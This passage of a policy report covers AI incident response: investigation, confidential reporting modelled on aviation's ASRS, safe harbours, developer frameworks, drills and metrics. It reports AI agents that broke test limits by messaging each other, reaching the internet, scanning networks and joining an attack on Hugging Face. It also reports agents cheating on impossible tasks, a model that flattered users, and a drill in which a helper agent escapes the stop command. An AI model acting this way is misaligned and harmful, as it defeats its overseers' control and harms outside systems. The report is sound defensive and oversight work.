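The best arrangement would combine investigations by the company, outside investigators and a statutory body. The company should start immediately, because only its staff know the systems. Outside investigators should arrive within days under a contract signed before any incident, with the right to choose their own questions and to publish a list of what the company removed from their report. In the most serious cases, the statutory body should take charge, compel the company to hand over anything it withholds,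 and settle disputes over redactions. The statutory body would have to hire much of its technical expertise at first.

That expertise is scarce enough to create conflicts of interest. METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before agents running on that model joined the attack on Hugging Face. If METR investigated why pre-release testing had not predicted the behaviour, it would be examining its own work. A statutory body could assign that question to someone else.

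## Encouraging candid reports and sharing lessons

Investigators can examine only the incidents they hear about, and what they learn has to reach the people who could face the same problem. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

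### Why people stay silent

The first person to see a failure is often someone who could be blamed for it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that individuals and companies commonly give fear of liability as a main reason for not reporting. Firms that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records, which leaves responders with less evidence.

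Hospitals have the most data on incident reporting. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* gives an estimate that 50% to 96% of patient safety incidents in the US go unreported. In England, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety* found significantly lower reporting rates at hospital trusts that had a reputation for punishing reporters. This is only a correlation, and those trusts may differ from others in many other ways. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected their reports from use in court.

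A company that cares only about money would compare two costs. Let *R* be the expected cost of reporting an incident, *C* the cost if outsiders discover that the company hid it, and *q* the probability that they do. Reporting is cheaper when

*q* > *R* / *C*

If reporting an incident costs a company $2 million and being caught not reporting it costs $10 million, the company saves money by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Legal protection that cuts the cost of reporting to $500,000 lowers that threshold to 5%. Fines alone may not be enough to make companies report, because New York can seek at most $1 million for a first failure to report. A company facing no other loss would rather risk that fine than spend $2 million.

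### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, but most aviation organisations opposed it because they did not trust the agency that could punish their members. As Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, recounts, the FAA then asked NASA to act as an "honest broker". NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe the process:

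1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an unsafe event on a form and sends it to NASA. A strip on the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They forward reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with copies to the FAA and the names left in.
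3. If there is a current hazard, such as a defective navigation aid, NASA sends an alert without identifying details to whoever can fix it. NASA cannot order a repair.
4. Analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete other identifying details. They replace the names of real airports with "ZZZ", according to the pilots' association AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*.
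6. The final record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original. FAA's *Business Rules* put the share of reports that get this far at less than 20%.

The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record it. But it will not impose a fine or suspend a pilot's certificate if:

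- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person filed a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

### What fifty years of reports show

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total exceeded 2.3 million.

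Protection from punishment probably contributed to this growth, but how much is unclear. An earlier FAA scheme for reporting near misses collapsed after the agency withdrew immunity, according to Eisenbraun, and reports rose about tenfold when NASA's system began. The FAA had apparently already offered to waive penalties in 1975, which suggests that having an independent body receive the reports mattered at least as much as the waiver.

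The reports have led to specific fixes. Near Las Vegas, for example, controllers had been assigning pilots an altitude of 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. After a second pilot reported this, NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented by such changes unknowable. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, who was trying to cut back the immunity, argued that the reports contained almost nothing useful that the agency did not already know. Pilots' and controllers' organisations strongly disagreed.

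The number of reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based on ASRS reports. Near misses in the ASRS database more than doubled in a decade, but *The New York Times*, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls*, could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or people were reporting more. Incentives also affect who reports. Air traffic controllers filed 44.5% of reports in the late 1970s but 3% in February 2026, probably because they now have their own reporting programme.

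### What would carry over to AI

NASA runs a similar system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted recipient are therefore not enough if companies see no benefit from reporting. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, because developers compete fiercely, their staff have almost no unions to help run such a programme, and AI incidents occur in many different industries.

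The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects individuals who could lose a government certificate. AI engineers usually have no such certificate and are more likely to fear their employer, while the employer fears regulators and lawsuits. The AI industry therefore needs both a confidential reporting channel for staff and separate legal protection for companies.

Removing names from reports also hides their source less well when there are so few developers. A report about a hacking test with a research model trained for collaboration would point to OpenAI even without the company's name. The recipient could wait and merge several similar reports, but that would delay warnings. Developers therefore have to rely more on legal limits on how others may use their reports.

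In the US, NIST could take the role NASA has in aviation because it does not regulate developers. The FAA promises not to seek the reports, and NASA promises not to release them. NIST would need a similar guarantee, because otherwise staff who report incidents would have to trust every agency that could ask NIST for the files.

### How cybersecurity shares flaws

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, also known as responsible disclosure, often gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes the details. OpenAI began this process in July when it told JFrog about the flaw in its package server. The practice suits ordinary software flaws better than a model's behaviour. A developer may never find a complete fix for a model that cheats on impossible tasks, so if it waits for one before publishing, the details could stay secret forever. Setting a date to review what to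 publish would prevent this.

Many industries also have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which collect signs of attacks from member companies and warn the others. For example, a bank can report a malicious internet address without telling its competitors that it was the victim. Senders often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels, to show how widely recipients may share a message. A centre for AI incidents could work the same way, but it would have to include testing firms and cloud companies, since several of the 2026 cases began with or passed through them.

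In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack or ways to defend against one. It limits their liability, exempts the sharing from antitrust law and keeps what they give the government out of public records. Those protections would probably cover the address of a server that agents had used in an attack, but are less likely to cover an account of why the agents attacked, which other developers would need in order to change how they train their own agents. Temporary protection can also lapse, as the act did in the autumn of 2025 before Congress extended it.

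### Arrangements and proposals for AI

**Sharing among developers.** In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about flaws that compromise models, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations or incident response plans. The capabilities include model autonomy, so the agreement would probably cover a warning about agents escaping from a test, but probably not a report about a chatbot that encourages delusions.

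The Forum piloted the arrangement among its six members and hopes to bring in other developers. It reports that the sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but its brief does not describe any. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) calls the details of how companies implement and use the agreement "unclear". An independent summary of how many warnings members exchanged, and what they changed as a result, would make the Forum's claims easier to assess.

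California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who raise concerns with the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

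These protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a package server might not qualify. In May, it would also have been hard to describe agents leaving each other notes as a catastrophic risk. The law is more useful to someone who discovers that a company is hiding a grave danger than to someone who notices an odd event that may turn out to matter.

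The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, including its title, date and description, the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the economic sector, and the system's data, model and task. If countries used the same fields, they could compare incidents without first agreeing on the same legal duties. For incidents involving agents, a shared form should also record which limit the agent broke and what stopped it. Wei and Heim expect that getting industry to adopt such standards may be difficult.

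On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for AI incident reporting at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would agree on categories of incidents and what information to share, then test secure ways to exchange it, and only then consider a wider framework.

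Wong pointed out that businesses and governments using the models also see serious failures and near misses, including ones that no law requires anyone to report. Their reports would help check what developers disclose. It would be sensible to start with a small pilot, in which countries can test a common form without giving up control of their own investigations. They could base the form on the OECD's criteria instead of designing it from scratch.

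### Would a safe harbour protect negligence?

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people from some penalties if they meet set conditions. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, the paper suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and gradually get it back if they participate in good faith.

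Critics could reasonably object that a careless company would file a report and escape the consequences. Aviation had this problem under the original ASRS rules, when one person's report protected everyone involved in the event and the FAA had to drop its case. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond complained that the immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the agency, replied that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA in time.

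In the 1979 compromise, the FAA limited the waiver to the person who filed the report and continued its investigations even when the waiver applied. People kept filing reports under this narrower protection, and by 2023 the monthly volume was more than 20 times that of the early years, though more flying and easier filing may explain much of the increase.

Newer rules also exclude serious misconduct from protection. In October 2026 the FAA finalised an order that keeps a government-industry partnership's safety information out of public records. The order does not cover possible crimes, intentional falsification or reckless conduct (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

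Under a safe harbour for AI, regulators could waive fines for a developer that promptly reports a near miss or a failed control, preserves the evidence and repairs the fault. The safe harbour should exclude concealment, false statements and reckless conduct, and leave victims free to seek compensation. It should also exclude incidents that harm outsiders, as ASRS excludes accidents, so a report in May about agents reaching the internet would have qualified, but a report in July about the attack on Hugging Face would not.

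Recklessness is the hardest exclusion to apply. A prosecutor might say that OpenAI's staff were reckless to let the test continue on 27 June, while OpenAI might call it an honest mistake. If a developer can't predict which view will prevail, the protection won't encourage it to report. The exclusion should therefore apply only if someone understood the danger and consciously ignored it. On the public evidence, the 27 June decision would still qualify for protection.

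### Sensitive details, competitors and lawsuits

A warning about an unrepaired flaw can list the settings other developers should check without explaining how to exploit the flaw. Publishing a method for getting weapons advice from a chatbot would be especially dangerous because the same method may work on other companies' models. Only the specialists who can test and block the method should receive its full text.

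Competition law is a smaller obstacle, but Wei and Heim list its effect on sharing safety information among the questions policymakers should settle. Competitors that meet to discuss incidents could also discuss prices or agree to delay a product. The Frontier Model Forum designed its legal arrangements partly to comply with antitrust law. Regulators could help by stating that companies may exchange facts about failures and repairs, but not about prices, customers or release dates. An independent centre could remove commercial details before passing a report on.

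Lawsuits and official inquiries are harder to deal with. As Hoefer points out, a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, and this could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios then reported that the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

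Confidentiality at one regulator may do little to reassure a company if another regulator can demand the company's own copy of the report. NASA can destroy an ASRS report once analysts finish with it, but a developer has to keep its records for investigators. Any protection would therefore have to bind other agencies and the courts.

Legal protection for incident reports should not stop the FTC from asking whether a company misled its customers. A law could bar anyone from using the report itself as proof of fault while leaving logs, emails and testimony available. Plaintiffs could still bring a case, but building it would take more work. Developers would still face some risk, because lawyers could use a report to work out which records to request. That risk is acceptable because it keeps companies accountable, and the waiver of fines would still give them a reason to report.

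### A specimen report

The sample report below is written as if OpenAI had filed it on 30 June 2026, about what its staff saw on 27 June. The events come from OpenAI's later account, but the severity rating, the evidence list and the status of the checks are invented.

| Field | Entry | Regulator | Other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and contact | OpenAI; incident lead's name and telephone number | Yes | No; the recipient forwards questions | No, unless outsiders were harmed |
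| Dates | Start unknown; staff noticed internet access in late May; alert on 27 June | Yes | Yes | Month only |
| Setting | Hacking evaluation with reduced safeguards | Yes | Yes | "Internal test" |
| Limits broken | Agents must work alone and stay off the internet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What happened | Agents exchanged messages through a package server, used it to reach the internet and scanned the research network | Yes | Yes | Short summary |
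| Technical route | Server product, version and settings | Yes | Settings to check now; the rest after repair | After repair |
| Still happening? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Once it has stopped |
| Outsiders affected | None known; check incomplete | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severity | 0 done, 2–4 possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cause | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Once investigators establish it |
| Evidence kept | Transcripts, server logs, copy of the model | List only | No | No |
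| Repair | None yet | Yes | Yes, with test results later | After repair |

The regulator would have seen that the activity was continuing and that nobody had finished checking for outside victims, which is enough reason to call OpenAI the same day. Other developers could have checked whether their own package servers let agents reach the internet or leave messages for one another.

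## Checking that the framework works

Written procedures are the easiest part of incident response for an outsider to check, but they are weak evidence that staff will follow them. Exercises and records of past incidents are better evidence but harder to obtain.

### What company frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scores the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. A score of 0% means the framework never mentions the subject. One criterion covers escalation procedures, and a full score on it requires a detailed description of what the company will do in an incident, including how it will reduce harm and share information.

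| Score on escalation procedures | Companies |
|---|---|
| 75% | NVIDIA |
| 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, Magic, OpenAI |
| 10% | Meta |
| 0% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver |

NVIDIA came first largely because it commits to regular drills. xAI describes its responses in some detail but leaves itself discretion at every step. Anthropic would have scored higher with the first version of its policy, which had a more detailed procedure than the version SaferAI assessed. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.)

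A company's overall score is a poor measure of its readiness for incidents, because this criterion makes up only about 1.6% of the total (a quarter of a quarter of a quarter). NVIDIA scored 16% overall, while OpenAI scored 33% overall and 25% on escalation.

SaferAI assessed only the text of the frameworks, so its scores don't reflect a company's private plans or whether it follows its published one. California's SB 53 also gives companies a reason to keep what they publish vague, since a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. A low score is therefore a good reason to ask for a company's internal plan, but it doesn't prove that the company lacks one.

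Different methods can also produce different verdicts on the same company. SaferAI gave Microsoft 0%, but *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) cites Microsoft as a company whose reporting channels cover serious incidents. Both can be right, because a reporting channel gives staff a place to report problems, while SaferAI was looking for what the company does after it receives a report.

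Ziosi and colleagues compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards such as ISO 31000, without scoring them. They found that the general standards do not explicitly address incident reporting, so a developer could follow ISO 31000 closely and still have no incident procedure. The standards are stronger on resources, which most company frameworks barely discuss. Ziosi and colleagues recommend protected channels for reporting incidents and a formal escalation process for serious ones.

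### What has changed since November 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no information on serious incident reporting frameworks at any of the five large Western developers it checked. The next edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Position in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A procedure for detecting events, alerting an "AI Incident Commander", assembling a team and reporting by the legal deadlines |
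| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Google DeepMind | Aims to tell authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, as before |
| Meta | Will give authorities summaries of risks from internal use "as appropriate", and update its published report after a major incident |
| xAI | No information found |

Anthropic wrote its procedure to comply with California's law and the EU's rules, which suggests that legislation prompted the clearest improvement. OpenAI reported its position in a survey. It had already accepted the deadlines in the EU's code of practice, so it presumably meant that it had no such policy of its own.

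Regulation had a similar effect in China. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) commended Chinese companies for practices that domestic law requires, including incident reporting. However, those reporting rules mainly concern unlawful content and would do little to prepare a company for an agent that breaks into someone else's server.

The index's grades are averages of seven experts' judgements. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that they are not based on an independent audit. OpenAI received a B- for information sharing, a category in which incident reporting is one of ten indicators. By 3 June, OpenAI staff had seen agents using the package server to reach the internet, but nobody relying on public documents and the company's answers could have known this.

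The Future of Life Institute also asked companies which emergency capabilities they had. The options included a tested way to return to an earlier model within 12 hours, a live drill in the past year, a named incident commander with a round-the-clock duty roster, and 24-hour contacts in government. Z.ai, a Chinese developer with no published safety framework, ticked every item. Anthropic sent links to its policies. OpenAI described its arrangements in prose and did not mention a drill, but it gave one fact that outsiders could check, its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users. This is better evidence than a ticked box, though replacing a public model is much easier than stopping agents that have spread through a research network.

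### What exercises can test

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident without touching any real systems. Organisers choose what they want to test and invite the people who would have to act in a real incident, including deputies. A facilitator describes the opening alert, then gives them new information at set times, such as a call from a journalist or a log that contradicts the first report. Participants say what they would do, who would authorise it and which document sets this out. An observer writes down each decision and every point where people were unsure. Afterwards, the group agrees on fixes, each with an owner and a deadline.

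CISA held its first AI exercise in 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. They examined their response procedures and looked for ways to share information with one another. CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook and then test it in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The first exercise covered incidents that endangered an AI system, other systems it enabled or created, or information stored on them. An agent that submits false visa applications would fall outside that scope, so the exercise is little evidence of readiness for a control incident.

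In-Q-Tel's exercises start from a failure with no attacker. In one 60-minute role-play that Brennen describes, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Participants have to decide what to do before anyone understands the fault. In-Q-Tel's guidebook covers this with a short-term containment plan, written before deployment, for handling the system during the weeks a diagnosis may take. Brennen also lists nine topics that a response policy should address, which organisers can turn into questions, such as how staff would reproduce the incident, when they should keep watching a system instead of stepping in, and who keeps a record of everyone who has handled the evidence.

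Tabletop exercises are good at revealing gaps in coordination, such as two managers who each think the other one decides. They cannot show that a shutdown command works or that the person on call will answer at three in the morning. Participants also tend to describe what they ought to do rather than what they would do. The paper walkthroughs that Gomez and colleagues ran in April were even narrower, testing only whether a set of escalation rules produced sensible answers. Testing technical controls requires a live drill, in which staff operate the real tools on a sealed copy of the system.

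Exercises and the plans they test are fairly cheap. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among possible investments in AI security. However, some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell security or monitoring services.

### Measures worth tracking

Each measure below is useful until someone's bonus or reputation depends on it.

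| Measure | How to calculate it | How to game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the agent's first forbidden action to the first alert or report | Date the start from the alert | Take the start from server logs |
| Time to contain | From the first alert to the last forbidden action | Stop counting when someone orders a shutdown | Check the affected party's logs |
| Time to notify | From the first alert to the affected party's receipt of a usable warning | Count an email to a public inbox | Count only from a reply |
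| Share found by outsiders | Incidents that outsiders reported first, divided by all incidents | Record many trivial internal finds | Calculate it for severe incidents only |
| Share of fixes completed | Fixes that passed a retest by their deadline, divided by all fixes promised | Promise only easy fixes | Have an outsider review the list |

A developer should report its longest containment time as well as the median and mean, because both averages can hide one very long incident. If it contains nine incidents in an hour each and a tenth in ten days, the median is one hour and the mean is about 25 hours.

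A company can easily lower the share of incidents found by outsiders without improving its own detection. If outsiders found four of its ten incidents, the share is 40%. If the company also records 30 trivial events that its own staff noticed, the share falls to 10%.

The number of incidents is the least useful figure, as it is in aviation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, but greater use of AI and more thorough reporting could each explain part of the rise.

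Developers can measure detection better by planting violations and counting how many the monitors catch. This fits the October guidance's advice to validate monitors. If the monitors catch 17 of 20, the measured detection rate is 85%. Even if they catch all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Someone outside the monitoring team should choose the violations, because engineers could otherwise tune the monitors to the examples they expect.

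### A drill, hour by hour

In this invented drill, a developer builds a sealed copy of a test environment and runs a harmless script that imitates 50 agents. A partner organisation provides a dummy server to play the victim. Staff know that a drill will happen this month, but not when, and every message carries the word "exercise". The organisers plant two faults:

- **A missed agent.** One of the agents starts a helper in a second computing cluster, which the stop command does not reach.
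- **A slow clock.** The gateway that records outgoing connections runs exactly one hour behind.

The slow clock helps to hide the missed agent, because connections made just after the shutdown appear to have happened before it.

| Actual time | Events | Signs in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | The test run starts | None yet |
| 09:00 | An agent uses a planted password to enter the partner's server; its helper then connects once a minute | The gateway dates the first connection 08:00, before the run began |
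| 09:12 | A monitor raises an alert and the on-call engineer declares an emergency | The monitor's clock and the gateway's disagree |
| 09:27 | The engineer stops the run | The dashboard shows all 50 agents stopped, but the gateway keeps adding entries |
| 10:00 | The incident lead asks whether the activity has ended; staff see a last connection at "09:00" and say yes | The number of entries is still rising |
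| 11:00 | The partner telephones to say that the logins are continuing | The partner's log gives the latest login as 11:00, the gateway's as 10:00 |
| 11:20 | Staff find the helper and cut off the second cluster | The partner confirms that the logins have stopped |
| 12:00 | Staff send the partner a written notice with corrected times and draft one for the authorities | The notice matches the partner's log |
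| 13:00 | A manager, played by an organiser, asks to restart the test | No log shows that the stop command now reaches both clusters, so the lead refuses |

A well-prepared team would find both faults before the partner calls. It would find the slow clock by comparing the first gateway entry with the start of the run, and the missed agent by checking whether new entries are still arriving. From 10:27, even the wrong timestamps fall after the shutdown, so looking at the log again would be enough to find the missed agent.

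Containment took 15 minutes from the alert according to the dashboard, but two hours and eight minutes according to the partner's log. A company that measured only from its own dashboard would have recorded the response as a success.

The organisers should then repeat the drill with different faults, since reusing the same ones would mostly test people's memories. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt, because a script can't improvise as a real agent might and the sealed copy may differ from the real network.

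Governments can run a similar test by sending their own reporting office a practice notice late on a Sunday night. The notice could describe an agent that is still inside a hospital's network. The organisers would measure how long it takes for someone with authority to reply and for a warning to reach the hospital.

### A short checklist

Much of this evidence is too sensitive to publish, but an auditor or regulator could inspect it in confidence. Illinois's law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and those audits would be a good time to inspect it.

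| What should be true | Document or log that would prove it |
|---|---|
| Someone can stop a test run at any hour without asking permission | The duty roster, and the access log from an unannounced night-time stop |
| Staff know which events start an emergency | The response plan's list of triggers, and alert records showing that staff acted on them |
| The stop command reaches every agent | The log of the latest stop test, alongside the gateway's log for the same hour |
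| The developer can find every copy of a model | The model inventory, and the results of the last search for unlisted copies |
| Monitors catch violations | The results for planted violations, including the misses |
| Evidence survives a shutdown | Transcripts and server logs recovered after the last drill, with matching times |
| Affected parties get a prompt warning | Copies of notices, with the times of the first alert and the recipient's reply |
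| Repairs work | A retest report from someone outside the team that made the repair |
| Exercises lead to changes | The last exercise report, and the dated list of fixes that followed |
| A government office acts on urgent notices | Its register of notices, with the times of receipt, first reading and any warning sent |
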